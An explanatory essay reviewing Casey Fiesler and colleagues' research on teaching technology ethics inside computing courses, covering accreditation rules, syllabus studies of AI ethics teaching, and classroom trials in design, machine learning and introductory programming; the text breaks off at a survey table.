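# Casey Fiesler's research on teaching technology ethics in computing courses

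## The argument for teaching ethics inside technical courses

Computing ethics concerns what people who build software owe to the people it affects. Universities in the United States have disputed for more than thirty years whether computing students should learn it in a separate course or inside the courses that teach them to program and build systems. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder with a law degree and a doctorate in human-centered computing, has studied the question since the late 2010s and argues that students need both. In the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Creative Speculation*, an interview about the unforeseen effects of new technology, she said she criticizes technology because she loves it.

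Fiesler did most of this research with colleagues, who led several of the studies. Michael Skirpan led the earliest of these, a trial in a Boulder design course reported in *Ethics Education in Context* (Skirpan, Beard et al., 2018). Jeffrey Saltz led a 2019 article on machine learning courses, Natalie Garrett a 2020 study of ethics in AI teaching, and Shamika Klassen a 2022 paper on ethical speculation, a structured way of imagining how a technology could later cause harm. Jessie J. Smith led a survey of instructors, *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses* (Smith, Payne et al., 2023). Fiesler was first author of a 2020 syllabus analysis with Garrett and Nathan Beard, and of *Integrating Ethics into Introductory Programming Classes* (Fiesler, Friske et al., 2021), which makes the case for integration most directly.

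Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies funded the 2021 paper and part of the 2023 paper through the Responsible Computer Science Challenge. The National Science Foundation also supported the 2023 paper. The Challenge funds curricula that integrate ethics into undergraduate computer science, so its backers already thought integration was worth trying before they saw the results. This doesn't discredit the studies, but it makes their measures of success worth examining closely.

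### A requirement without a format

ABET, which accredits computing degrees in the United States, requires programs to teach ethics but lets them decide how. Under its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026*, graduates must be able to "make informed judgments in computing practice based on legal and ethical principles", and the curriculum must cover the effects of computing on individuals, organizations and society. The criteria "specify topics, but do not prescribe specific courses", so a department could comply with one course or a dozen small modules.

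Fiesler and colleagues cite a 2009 analysis of accredited programs by Rick Homkes and Robert Strikwerda, which found that ethics was most commonly taught in a required standalone course in the third or fourth year. The computing department or another department, such as philosophy, taught the course. A separate course is attractive partly because ABET asks programs for documented evidence that students attain each outcome, and the course puts graded work on ethics in one place.

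ABET's draft criteria for degree programs in artificial intelligence and machine learning list "Ethics and responsible AI" as one of seven fundamental topics, again without prescribing a course. CSAB (2026), the society that leads on computing criteria within ABET, announced that the accrediting commission had approved criteria for such degrees in July 2026, with a final vote on 6 November 2026 and a start in fall 2027.

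Complaints about this predate the current criteria. In 1994 Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn asked in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, why computer science education so often left out social and ethical concerns if these were integral to designing systems. In *Computing Consequences*, Huff and Martin (1995) gave examples of what graduates would face at work, including the question of who is accountable when bugs in medical software kill patients. A year later they and two colleagues, Donald Gotterbarn and Keith Miller, formally proposed making ethics and social impact a new required area of study in *Implementing a Tenth Strand in the CS Curriculum* (Martin, Huff et al., 1996). The National Science Foundation funded the project behind the proposal.

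The online text of that report, *Implementing the Tenth Strand*, recommends both a dedicated course and modules inside core courses, but prefers the modules if a department can manage only one. It lists as a weakness of the dedicated course that only one faculty member needs to know the material. It suggests, for example, that a lecture on software testing could cover the human costs that affect when to stop testing. In a programming assignment, students could rank candidates for an organ transplant by a priority scheme of their own and then justify the scheme.

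The transplant exercise prompted a letter to *Communications of the ACM* objecting that discussing the social and ethical impact of computing "is not doing computer science", and that it was hard to imagine a computer scientist teaching such things. Fiesler and colleagues credit the letter to one professor in 1996; *From Awareness to Action*, a later account sympathetic to the project, dates it to April 1997 and gives it more than one author. To the complaint that the subject fell outside the discipline, the project's defenders replied that the same test would exclude software engineering and human-computer interaction. The letter's other complaint, that ethics belonged to philosophers and sociologists, is still the most serious objection to integration.

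### What is wrong with one late course

Fiesler and colleagues find three flaws in relying only on standalone ethics courses. First, many students who learn to program never major in computing, so a requirement for majors misses them. In *What Our Tech Ethics Crisis Says About the State of Computer Science*, an essay for a general audience published in How We Get To Next, Fiesler recalls taking three programming courses as an undergraduate in another field and hearing nothing about ethics in any of them. The essay appeared in the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. An ethics course for computer science majors might have missed both Aleksandr Kogan, the psychology researcher who built the app that collected the data, and Christopher Wylie, the whistleblower, who had taught himself data science.

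The next flaw is that teaching ethics apart from the technical courses suggests to students that it isn't part of technical practice. As an example of where this leads, Fiesler's essay describes a computer scientist who had presented an algorithm for identifying gang crimes and, when asked about unintended side effects, answered, "I'm just an engineer." She objects that the speaker did not think it was an engineer's job to look for such effects, whether or not anyone could have found them all. She draws a comparison with a construction site, where the presence of safety engineers doesn't allow anyone else to leave live wires lying around and call them the safety engineer's problem.

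The last flaw is timing. Students form their professional values as they study, and after two or three years of computing courses that never mention ethics, it may be too late to add it. Fiesler and colleagues compare ethics to documenting code, a habit teachers try to instill from the start.

These flaws do not count equally against a standalone course. A department could fix the timing by moving the course to the first year, and improve its reach by opening it to everyone. Only separation is inherent in the format, so the case for integration depends mostly on whether separation does the harm that Fiesler and colleagues attribute to it. Some evidence suggests that it does. Skirpan and colleagues cite earlier research in which students who met ethics outside a technical context often came away thinking it irrelevant to them. In *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), Grosz, Grant and colleagues report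 that at Harvard even students committed to ethical reasoning quickly lost sight of it when absorbed in a technical design task. This is a teachers' observation and not a measurement, but it suggests why separation might matter. If people forget about ethics while they are building something, that is when they need to practice it. The claim about timing is less well supported. The comparison with documentation is plausible, but Fiesler and colleagues offer no study of when computing students' values form.

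### Continuous, in situ, perspectival

Skirpan and colleagues drew on their design course to propose three principles for integrating ethics into technical courses. The first, which they call "continuous," is that ethics should come in small doses throughout the degree. For instance, instructors in a department could agree to add short reflective writing assignments to several courses, so that no single course has to take on much of the work. An introductory course could raise dilemmas that later courses return to.

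Teaching ethics "in situ" means raising an ethical question alongside the technical material it comes from. In a data science or machine learning course, students might examine how income, zip code and race correlate in US census data, then build a classifier that predicts voting or employment. They would see that a harmless-looking field can act as a proxy for a sensitive one. Few technical AI courses list ethics among their topics, although machine learning seems like the easiest place to do this.

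Skirpan and colleagues use "perspectival" to mean that students should recognize that an issue looks different to different people, and then translate that disagreement into competing technical choices. In their example for a security course, students would go through the privacy options that Google or Facebook offers and work out what information the platform collects, what users trade away, and how the interests of a journalist and a photographer might differ. Unlike a seminar discussion, the exercise ends with students turning these differences into a decision about a system, which makes it hard to argue that they have not been doing computer science.

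Skirpan and colleagues had tried their activities in only one course, so their examples for other courses are suggestions. The later papers support keeping standalone ethics courses, although Skirpan and colleagues' contrast between the continuous approach and "a one-off course" can suggest otherwise. Fiesler and colleagues call standalone courses pedagogically important and object only to treating them as the whole solution. Smith and colleagues propose that specialists, some of them from other departments, teach ethical theory in depth in a standalone course, while modules in technical courses cover the applied questions that belong to each field. This is close to the 1996 tenth strand proposal.

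### The objection about expertise

Integration requires computing instructors to teach a subject most of them never studied. In the How We Get To Next essay, Fiesler wondered whether it was a good idea to insist that instructors who may know little about ethics suddenly work it into their classes. Most of the instructors whom Smith and colleagues surveyed felt confident in their own ability to teach it, but some shared her doubt. One respondent wanted to leave the subject to philosophers, "who have actual expertise in moral philosophy". Another thought ethics belonged in computing classes but worried that colleagues would "do it poorly".

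A separate course taught by specialists addresses this worry best, because the teacher knows the literature, can answer the hard questions, and has a whole term to cover them. But students then learn ethics entirely apart from their technical work, and everyone else in the department can keep teaching as before.

In Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program, philosophers teach ethics inside computing courses rather than in a separate course. A doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy joins a computing course as a teaching assistant and, with the professor, picks a topic in the course that raises an ethical problem. The philosopher then teaches one or two class sessions on it and sets an assignment. Grosz and colleagues piloted this in fourteen courses over three semesters in 2017 and 2018. In the machine learning course, students began with rival theories of wrongful discrimination and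 applied them to an employer whose hiring procedure had a sound business rationale but produced results that correlated with race. They then studied conflicts between formal definitions of fairness, and had to design a hiring algorithm and defend their choices.

In every course surveyed, at least 80 percent of the students who responded found the session interesting. The share who agreed that it had helped them think more clearly about the moral issues ranged from 60 percent in the introductory AI course to 100 percent in a course on data systems. These are self-reports collected after a class or two. The program rests on the hypothesis that repeated exposure across a degree will make ethical thinking a habit, and Grosz and colleagues acknowledged that they still had to find ways to measure this. Fiesler and colleagues claim more than this evidence supports when they write that the program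 "has been effective in overcoming the shortcomings of standalone classes".

They also call it resource-intensive, and they are right. One philosopher can serve three or four courses a term. Philosophy departments need their doctoral students for their own teaching, so Harvard added postdoctoral fellows, who need salaries, training and an administration that works across university divisions. A college without a graduate program in philosophy would have an even harder time. The professor also has to take part. Grosz and colleagues found that students saw the module as a core part of the course when the professor attended the session and the assignment counted toward the grade.

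The remaining option is for computing instructors to teach the material themselves, which is the cheapest arrangement and the only one that could plausibly reach every technical course. Narayanan and Vallor (2014), a computer scientist and a philosopher outside Fiesler's circle, argued that software engineering professors are in the best position to start the conversation about ethics. Fiesler's own trial in introductory programming did not fully test this arrangement, because ethics experts from outside the courses drafted the programming assignments and guest speakers led much of the discussion. Fiesler and colleagues describe this dependence on outside help as "not necessarily sustainable".

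*You Can't Sit With Us* (Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei, 2021) makes a harsher criticism than the one about competence. Scheuerman worked in Fiesler's department, and the study draws on a list of courses that Fiesler had crowdsourced. The paper accuses AI ethics teaching of "exclusionary pedagogy", in which computer science reduces ethics to what suits computational methods and excludes disciplines that have other ways of knowing. It argues that this produces the "ethical unicorn", a technologist with a little social awareness who expects to solve the whole problem alone. Raji and colleagues direct this criticism as much at ethics modules inside technical courses as at standalone courses.

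They argue that harm from AI systems comes more often from institutions than from lapses of individual judgment, and that engineers are often absent when executives or sales staff make the important decisions. Their historical example is the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed in 1907. An official inquiry blamed the engineer Theodore Cooper, but a later study of the organizations involved found confused contracts behind the failure. If they are right, Fiesler's comparison with the construction site is weaker, because a worker who sees a live wire can usually do something about it, while a programmer who sees a harmful product may have no say in whether the company ships it.

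The evidence for the charge is mixed. Raji and colleagues reviewed 254 AI ethics courses at 132 universities and had full syllabi for 84 of them. Computer science departments taught 83 of the courses. Science and engineering departments together accounted for about 44 percent, and the humanities, social sciences and professional schools for about 52 percent, so computer science does not monopolize the subject. The review does show that the disciplines teach it largely in isolation. Only four courses came from an explicitly interdisciplinary effort, only one syllabus mentioned that disciplines differ in method, and each side mostly assigned authors from its own disciplines. Raji and colleagues also claim that teaching individual morality makes no noticeable difference to what students later do. They cite a 1991 article from the *Journal of Moral Education*, which, judging by its title, is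 about education and development in general and not about computing.

Smith and colleagues address the worry about expertise, though they were answering their survey respondents, not Raji and colleagues. They write that nobody is asking a machine learning instructor to read Kant, and that an expert in machine learning should be able to learn enough about the ethics of that one field to teach it competently. This demand seems to me too modest for instructors who defer to philosophers to refuse, since explaining how a classifier picks up bias from its training data first of all requires knowledge of classifiers.

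The reply is less effective against Raji and colleagues, because their complaint was not that computing instructors know too little moral philosophy. An instructor could master the applied ethics of machine learning and still teach students to look for the remedy in a better model, when the remedy lies in regulation, in a contract, or in listening to the people affected. Smith and colleagues partly address this by recommending guest lectures, joint work between departments, and courses that computing professors teach with sociologists or philosophers. Raji and colleagues recommend much the same, and add projects that students from different disciplines complete together. Integration is compatible with all of these measures but does not bring them about, since a department could adopt every one of Skirpan's principles without involving anyone from outside.

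### AI literacy

By 2026 the argument had moved beyond computing degrees. A second notice from CSAB (2026) describes a proposal to require every accredited computing program to cover the responsible use of artificial intelligence, with final action due in fall 2027. Fiesler wants broader ethics teaching that reaches more people. *AI Ethics for Everyone with Casey Fiesler* (2026), the abstract of a talk for NCWIT, a group that works to widen participation in computing, begins with the old complaint that educators and the industry treat ethics as a specialization or as "someone else's job". It links that habit to hierarchies, often gendered, that have long shaped what counts as computing and who belongs in it.

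Fiesler then redefines AI literacy in the talk, saying that people should know how AI systems work and what their impacts are, not just how to use them. By this definition, nearly everyone needs to learn about AI, so a course for majors misses even more of the people it should reach. Her definition also gives critics of computer science some of what they want, because Fiesler argues that a far more diverse group than the people who build AI can learn enough to criticize it.

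*Correction: in the paragraph on Smith and colleagues' reply about Kant, the garbled clause should read "this seems too modest a demand to refuse".*

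## What course syllabi show about ethics and AI teaching

People who argue for integrating ethics into technical courses assume that most of these courses leave it out. Fiesler and several co-authors checked this by coding the topics, readings and goals that instructors list in their syllabi. Many of the syllabi came from a spreadsheet that Fiesler opened to the public in 2017.

### The public spreadsheet

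Instructors added their own courses to the spreadsheet, giving the university, department, level and, where possible, a link to the syllabus. It listed 57 courses on 20 November 2017, when Boing Boing publicized it in the blog post *More than 50 tech ethics courses, with links to syllabi*. Javed, Nasir and colleagues found 259 courses there in January 2021 (*Get Out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*).

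The entries have little in common beyond the theme. Some are professional ethics courses that computer science majors must take. One is a graduate communication course at the University of Washington organized around the television series *Black Mirror*. Brown University's entry is an ordinary artificial intelligence course with a week on philosophy and a week on social and ethical issues. Fiesler listed one of her own courses and noted that only about three weeks of it dealt with ethics.

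Both teachers and researchers have used the list. The *Syllabus* of an ethics course from fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning online, points students to it to show how much such courses can vary. Javed and colleagues started with the list's 259 courses, kept the 123 that were in English and related to AI, and added 43 others to make the set less American. About 70 percent of the courses in the resulting set were still in North America.

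Javed and colleagues used topic modeling, a statistical method that groups words that often occur together, and counted the verbs that signal different kinds of learning goal. Computer science syllabi leaned towards creating and applying, while humanities and law syllabi leaned towards remembering and understanding. The researchers concluded that future engineers learn to build systems with little sense of whether these are legal or socially desirable, while future lawyers learn the risks with little practice in weighing them against benefits. This agrees with Raji and colleagues' finding that the disciplines teach AI ethics in isolation. But both groups of researchers took courses from the same spreadsheet, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if their samples were independent.

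Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2020) analyzed the list in *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?*, a paper for the annual symposium of SIGCSE, the Association for Computing Machinery's group on computer science education. They coded 115 syllabi and collected basic data on 202 courses. They expected that more instructors would need guidance on what to teach as departments integrated ethics into existing courses. Law and policy, privacy and surveillance, philosophy, and inequality, justice and human rights each appeared in more than half of the syllabi. Most courses covered both ethics and policy. Among courses devoted to a single subject, AI was the most common.

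Other researchers still rely on this paper for what computing ethics courses contain. Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *‘Do I Have to Take This Class?’*, call it the most comprehensive review of such courses, and *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) also cites it. Weichert and colleagues report that computer science departments offered or cross-listed 58 percent of the courses, but they seem to have misread the number. It appears to come from a count of 67, which is 58 percent of the 115 syllabi but only a third of the 202 courses. If a third is correct, most of the courses came from outside computer science, so the list is poor evidence that computing departments had taken up the subject.

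People with philosophy degrees taught 40 of the courses, although philosophy departments offered only 26. This is relevant to the objection about expertise, because it means that at least 14 courses in other departments had a teacher trained in philosophy, without a program on the scale of Harvard's.

The spreadsheet consists almost entirely of courses that cover ethics, so it cannot show how common such courses are. It probably also overrepresents instructors who are active on social media and comfortable sharing their materials.

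### How many AI courses mentioned ethics

In *Integrating ethics within machine learning courses*, Saltz, Skirpan and colleagues (2019) collected every course in AI, machine learning and data science at the 20 computer science programs that *U.S. News & World Report* ranked highest in the United States. Because the courses were not chosen for their ethics content, the researchers could use them to estimate how common ethics was. The article also includes ethical questions for student projects and some teaching modules.

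Of the 186 courses, 36 mentioned a topic such as privacy, fairness or bias in the syllabus or course description, but some of these were standalone ethics courses. Only 12 percent of the technical courses mentioned such a topic, even though the researchers "erred on the side of inclusivity" in deciding what counted. If every course was either technical or about ethics, about 20 of roughly 170 technical courses mentioned ethics.

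This is the most direct evidence for the assumption behind integration, but it comes only from the top 20 programs, which may teach less ethics than others do. Weichert and colleagues found that, among American universities in an international top 200 for computer science, those requiring a standalone ethics course had an average rank of 120, while those offering none averaged 65. The comparison covers only 43 universities and ignores ethics taught inside technical courses, but it is a reason not to apply the 12 percent to American computing departments in general.

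### What AI ethics courses covered

Garrett, Beard and Fiesler (2020), in *More Than "If Time Allows"*, combined the AI courses from the spreadsheet with those from the survey of top programs. After removing duplicates, they had 31 standalone ethics courses from 22 American universities and 20 technical courses from 12. Two researchers coded the topics and settled disagreements by discussion. They analyzed the two kinds of course separately because a machine learning course wouldn't be expected to cover as much ethics as a standalone ethics course.

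The standalone courses covered these topics:

| Topic | Share of 31 courses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 87% | COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend; a Google product that labeled a Black woman a gorilla |
| Automation and robots | 71% | Lost jobs, autonomous weapons, self-driving cars, robot rights |
| Law and policy | 55% | Predictive policing, European data protection law |
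| Philosophy and morality | 45% | Human responsibility and dignity, the existential threat of AI |
| Consequences of algorithms | 45% | Filter bubbles, propaganda, targeted advertising |
| Privacy | 32% | Cambridge Analytica, Facebook's friend suggestions |
| Future of AI | 26% | Superintelligence, the singularity, the future of human jobs |
| History of AI | 19% | The history of computing, ideas about intelligence |

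Adding or removing one course would change a topic's share by about three percentage points. Garrett and colleagues also warned against reading the percentages as a measure of importance, because the categories overlap. An instructor might discuss facial recognition in a class on privacy, bias or law. Privacy in particular came up under other headings, so the 32 percent figure understates how many courses covered it.

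The overlap also makes it hard to tell how many courses discussed catastrophic risks from AI. The future of AI category included superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and the singularity (a hypothetical point of runaway technological change), but also the future of human jobs. Existential threat fell under philosophy and morality. University courses covered these subjects before 2020, but the 26 percent is not a count of the courses that did. Instructors assigned the debate between Elon Musk, who wanted regulation in advance, and Mark Zuckerberg, who considered Musk's fears harmful.

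Only two of the 31 syllabi mentioned traditional ethical theories such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, or deontology, which judges them by duties. Where reading lists were available, most included news articles. Even instructors of standalone courses rarely listed ethical theory, which gives some support to Smith and colleagues' reply that a machine learning instructor need not read Kant. Some instructors may have taught it without mentioning it in the syllabus.

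### Bias, fairness and privacy in the last two classes

The 20 technical courses mostly listed bias, fairness and privacy. Three covered differential privacy, a technique that reduces the risk of a machine learning system exposing sensitive training data. Others listed only "ethics". Few gave readings or explanations, but Garrett and colleagues suspected that instructors often treated bias and fairness as mathematical concepts. For example, a student can learn to calculate whether a risk score makes more errors for one racial group than another without asking whether a court should use the score.

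Yacoby (2026) describes the same division of labor in *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts*. In Yacoby's account, technical courses are well placed to deal with bias in methods and data, but moral and legal questions about using a system often come up only in non-technical courses on AI and society. This is an experienced teacher's judgment rather than a count, but it suggests why a list of topics can make ethics look more fully integrated than it is, since "fairness" in a syllabus could mean a formula, an argument about justice or both.

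Among the few technical courses that mentioned ethics, one raised it on the first day, most left it to the last two classes, and one listed it as a topic for discussion only "if time allows". These courses did include ethics, but a lecture at the end of term, after students have finished building things, keeps much of the separation that Fiesler objects to in standalone courses. Moving ethics into a technical course does little by itself if the instructor treats it as the part to drop when the course falls behind schedule.

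Garrett and colleagues took a kinder view. They commended instructors for including ethics despite having so little time, and thought that even listing it as a topic shows students that it is part of technical practice. They suggested saving time by building ethics into existing assignments, as some instructors had done with projects on "technology for social good". Students on such projects, they wrote, would learn to solve social problems while "necessarily considering the implications of those solutions". Such projects don't guarantee this, however. A student who builds a tool to help a charity may simply conclude that social problems need better tools, which is the habit that Raji and colleagues criticize.

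A better suggestion is to bring a wider range of topics from the standalone courses into the technical ones. The standalone courses often covered courts, the military and medicine, which all use the kinds of systems that machine learning students learn to build.

### What was missing, and what a syllabus cannot show

Garrett and colleagues compared their topics with an existing review of AI ethics guidelines and found three gaps. Only one course mentioned accessibility for people with disabilities. Gender often came up as a kind of bias, but no syllabus specifically mentioned the lack of diversity in the AI workforce. They also said sustainability was missing from both the courses and the guidelines, although elsewhere they record it once among the technical courses. They expected AI's environmental effects to matter more as its demand for computing power grew.

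A course may cover topics that its syllabus omits. An instructor may discuss accessibility for an hour under the heading of bias, or answer a student's question about it. For some of the technical courses, Garrett and colleagues had only a catalog description, which leaves out far more than a syllabus. Students may also learn about AI in a required general ethics course that would not have counted as an AI course in either collection. An instructor can also list a topic and never reach it, as could happen in the course marked "if time allows."

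Syllabi provide even less information about the quality of teaching, such as how an instructor runs a discussion, whether students take the subject seriously, or what they remember a year later. The 12 percent figure is therefore evidence that technical AI courses rarely listed ethics in their syllabi, but not that integrating ethics would make students better at noticing or preventing harm.

### Later counts of AI courses

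Newer surveys have not found that ethics has become routine in AI courses. In *How AI Ethics is Taught*, Aljedaani and Parthasarathy (2026) examined 955 publicly available syllabi for AI-related courses at top American universities and found ethics in 83, or about 9 percent. Most of the 83 were technical courses that gave ethics one or two sessions. The share in the 2019 survey, including standalone courses, was 19 percent. This difference does not prove a decline, because the newer survey covers five times as many syllabi and may use different definitions of AI courses and ethics content. But it makes a large increase unlikely, at least in what instructors list in their syllabi.

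Parthasarathy also worked on *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025), which found AI ethics in only 75, or 2.2 percent, of 3,395 computing syllabi from leading engineering institutions. The percentage is low partly because the total covers computer science and related fields in general, including courses where nobody would expect AI ethics. The time given to the subject is more informative. Of the 75 courses, 60 percent spent a single session on it, 20 percent spent two and 13 percent spent about a week. The remaining 7 percent were entire courses on AI ethics.

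The Indian courses also emphasized different topics. Privacy, law and data governance appeared in 42 percent of them, accountability in 32 percent, and algorithmic bias and fairness in 18 percent. Bias had been the most common topic in the American technical courses of 2020. Mittal and colleagues do not claim that their sample is representative, and different coding could explain part of the difference. Still, the American list does not show what everyone teaches.

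In *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, Hooper (2026) returned to one of the omissions from 2020. Hooper used Google to find 24 AI ethics syllabi from 2023 to 2025, nearly all from top-tier American-style research universities, and coded 285 topics in them. Of these, 194 concerned AI's effects on people and society, and only nine its effects on the environment. Eight of those nine were tied to present-day uses of AI, and none to ethical theory or the long-term future.

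Hooper counted each topic once per syllabus, so the nine environmental topics could come from as many as nine courses or from just a few. The subject was somewhat more common than in 2020, when none of the standalone courses seems to have listed it, but it remained marginal even after the energy use of data centers had become a public issue. One researcher did the main coding and a second checked it, with agreement of at least 70 percent, so the counts are approximate, but the gap between 194 and nine is far too wide for coding disagreements to explain.

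Hooper also found only nine topics about the distant or hypothetical future of AI, such as the singularity and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. This doesn't show that instructors lost interest since 2020, when 26 percent of courses covered the future of AI, because Hooper's figure counts topics rather than courses. If the nine topics came from nine different courses out of the 24, the share would be 37.5 percent, an increase.

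### What degrees require

Students might learn ethics in a separate required course even if their AI courses don't cover it. Weichert and colleagues looked for such courses in the published requirements of 250 computer science degrees in 33 countries. They took universities from an international ranking and added the remaining American research universities. A third of the degrees required a standalone course on computing ethics, and 46 percent of departments did not offer one. The rest offered it as an option or elective.

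In the United States, 45 percent of public universities and 26 percent of private ones required an ethics course, compared with 24 percent of universities elsewhere. Weichert and colleagues suggest that degrees outside the United States are often shorter and leave students less choice, so departments have less room for ethics. But they argue that a department that chooses nearly all of its students' courses has even more responsibility to include it.

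This review counts only standalone courses, which is its main weakness for the argument about integration. A department that had put ethics into every technical course, as Skirpan and colleagues propose, would be recorded as offering none. In a European survey of 61 universities, 36 percent taught no computer ethics in any form, according to Weichert and colleagues, so 64 percent taught some. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computing students' job searches, reports that 38 percent of universities in the same survey taught it as a standalone course. Universities chose whether to answer, so the 64 and 38 percent figures may both be too high, but a good deal of ethics teaching evidently takes place outside standalone courses.

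Barkhuff and Zegura (2026), in *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, counted both standalone ethics courses and ethics requirements met inside technical courses. In a random sample of 100 four-year computer science programs in the United States, including the small colleges that earlier reviews had left out, they found that 55 percent required some ethics. With a sample that size, the true figure could plausibly be between 45 and 65 percent. Weichert and colleagues' overall figure was 33 percent, but 40 percent of the American universities in their review required a standalone course, which is closer to Barkhuff and Zegura's result. Requirements met inside technical courses may explain some of the remaining difference, and the choice of universities may explain the rest.

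Weichert and colleagues wondered whether ABET should explicitly require an ethics course. Barkhuff and Zegura found that accreditation was already a major factor in whether a program required ethics. An older survey is consistent with that finding. Of 50 accredited programs that Michael Quinn studied in 2006, 55 percent required an ethics course taught by the computing department and another 15 percent required one taught elsewhere. Departments that seek accreditation may be more likely to teach ethics for other reasons, so comparing accredited and unaccredited programs doesn't show how much of the difference is due to ABET.

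## Classroom trials in design, machine learning and programming courses

Between 2018 and 2021, Fiesler and her co-authors published three classroom trials of ethics teaching, set in a design course, machine learning projects and introductory programming. The trials are fairly good evidence that instructors can fit ethics into technical work without much disruption, but much weaker evidence that students learned to reason about ethics.

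### Five weeks of design

Skirpan and colleagues taught an upper-level undergraduate course in human-centered computing, the study of how to design systems around the people who use them. The five-week summer course had 31 students, 23 of them computer science majors. Half of the grade came from a group project in which each team designed an interface, tested it on users, and then researched the social effects it might have as a commercial product.

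On the first day, the instructors asked whether Facebook was good or bad for society and had students stand along a line between the two answers. They asked the same about face recognition, and then about Facebook using face recognition to identify people nobody had tagged. Students who had approved of both Facebook and face recognition had to decide whether they also approved of the combination. Students at different points on the line explained their positions, and anyone who changed their mind could move.

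In a more technical workshop in the third week, students saw the kind of data that the university's online courseware collects and had to invent a metric for finding good candidates for graduate school. They then designed a "wealth index" based on Facebook profiles and a system to flag fake news when publishers uploaded it. After each task, the class looked for biases, unfair consequences and ways to game the design. For example, a metric that counted log-ins would favor students with free time and a reliable internet connection.

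Thirty students answered open-ended questions before and after the course. For one, they said what they would ask an employer who offered them a job designing an app to sort people's photos, and the number who raised an ethical concern rose from 10 to 19. For another, they said which users might have issues with an app that shared the locations of house parties, or whom it might harm, and the number who mentioned privacy or social harms rose from 9 to 19.

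The scoring was lenient, however. Two research assistants gave full credit to any answer that mentioned ethics, social implications, privacy or consent. One successful answer to the employer question, quoted by Skirpan and colleagues, asks about sorting algorithms and the app's functions before ending, "How are photos being stored and who has access to them?" A student could ask that sensible question without having thought about what the employer owes to the people in the photos. The trial also had no control group. After five weeks with instructors who kept returning to social consequences, students may have learned to notice them, or just learned what their instructors wanted to hear.

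Students answered three further questions only at the end. Of the 30 students, 26 mentioned ethics when asked what they would take away from the course, and 25 did when asked what they would do differently. Only 14 did when asked to name the one thing most applicable to their careers. Skirpan and colleagues had hoped for more, but 14 seems respectable for a course that mainly teaches design methods.

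The instructors also wanted to know whether ethics had displaced the core material. Grades and project quality looked much the same as in earlier years, and students still listed methods such as user testing among the things they had learned. This is reassuring, although the comparison is the instructors' own. The shortage of time had more effect on the technical side of the ethical issues. The course raised questions that depended on machine learning or cryptography but couldn't cover either in depth.

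### Questions for a machine learning project

Ethics fits easily into design courses because they already focus on people. Saltz and colleagues studied machine learning, where few technical courses listed ethics. They conducted a systematic literature review and produced a framework of ethics questions for teams to ask about their projects. They report that in a pilot with 85 students, the framework helped students identify and articulate the main ethical considerations in their machine learning projects.

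The framework has ten questions. Data Science PM's *10 data science ethics questions* gives an idea of what they might cover, though it does not cite Saltz and colleagues and may differ from their list. It covers the laws that apply to a project, who is accountable for harm, and whether the people who supplied the data would expect this use of it. It also covers ordinary technical decisions, such as discarding records with missing values, which may amplify a bias in the data. A student predicting loan repayments might do this to tidy up a file and end up with a model trained on few people who are paid in cash.

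The pilot supports using a framework like this as an aid during a project. It provides less evidence of what students will do later without one, because a student who has just read a question about privacy is likely to write something about privacy. Lists of this kind also tend to omit whether the team should build the system at all. None of Data Science PM's ten questions covers this, and Raji and colleagues think engineers often have no part in such decisions.

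Saltz and colleagues also wrote three example modules that bring ethical questions into standard machine learning assignments. The topics include linear regression, which predicts a number from other numbers, and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025, *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula*). Machine learning courses already teach these methods, so an instructor could add the ethical questions without finding room for a new subject. The 85 students tested only the framework, so their results don't show how well the modules work.

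### Ads and admissions for beginners

Fiesler and colleagues ran the largest trial in the 2019–20 academic year, in three introductory programming courses at Boulder. One had about 700 students, mostly majoring in computer science or engineering. Another had 170, mainly from other science and engineering subjects, and the third had about 200 each semester, many of them from communication and journalism. In each course, new assignments that taught the same programming but raised an ethical problem replaced two of the six or eight regular ones.

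One assignment used personalized advertising to teach conditionals, the "if this, then that" rules of a program. Students first wrote code to show dog food ads to dog owners. They then used a person's number of friends to guess whether that person was an extrovert, and chose an ad with a dog or a cat to match. Finally, they used zip code and age to choose between expensive and cheap products. By the end, their programs chose ads based on guesses about things users had never disclosed. The class then discussed Cambridge Analytica, which had used inferred personality traits to decide how to advertise to people.

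The other assignment, on college admissions, taught students to loop through a list and to read and write files. It went roughly as follows:

1. Students received a file of fictional applicants, each with a grade average, an SAT score, a score for the difficulty of their high school courses, and a score for "demonstrated interest". Colleges estimate this last quantity from whether an applicant opens their emails, visits their website or follows them on social media.
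2. The program multiplied each number by a weight, based on a survey of admissions officers, and added up the results.
3. It returned a list of recommended applicants.
4. Students then considered whom the formula might miss, such as an applicant with no interest score because there was no computer at home, or one with excellent grades who had a single bad day at the SAT.
5. They wrote more code to find such outliers.

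A small example shows the effect. The weights and scores here are invented, with every score out of 100.

| | Grades (40%) | Test (30%) | Curriculum (20%) | Interest (10%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 95 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 83 |
| Applicant B | 85 | 80 | 85 | 100 | 85 |

Applicant A is ahead on all three academic measures but ranks lower, because A loses ten points for a zero on the interest score, the smallest component. If A has no computer at home, the zero reflects the household's income rather than A's interest in the college. Dropping the interest score and scaling up the other weights gives A about 92 and B about 83. But that change would also help an applicant who owns a computer and doesn't care about the college, and no program could distinguish the two cases from these data, because both applicants would have the same zero. A student could have the program flag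 such cases for a person to check, which raises the question the class discussed afterwards of how much of the decision an algorithm should make.

The ethics is tightly integrated with the programming, because the line of code that produces the total also creates the ethical problem. Even a student who skipped the discussion would have had to write code to check for applicants whom the formula treats badly.

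### What the students reported

At the end of the spring semester, 135 of the roughly 700 students in the largest course answered a survey comparing the new assignments with their other ones.

| | Less | About the same | More |
|---|---|---|---|
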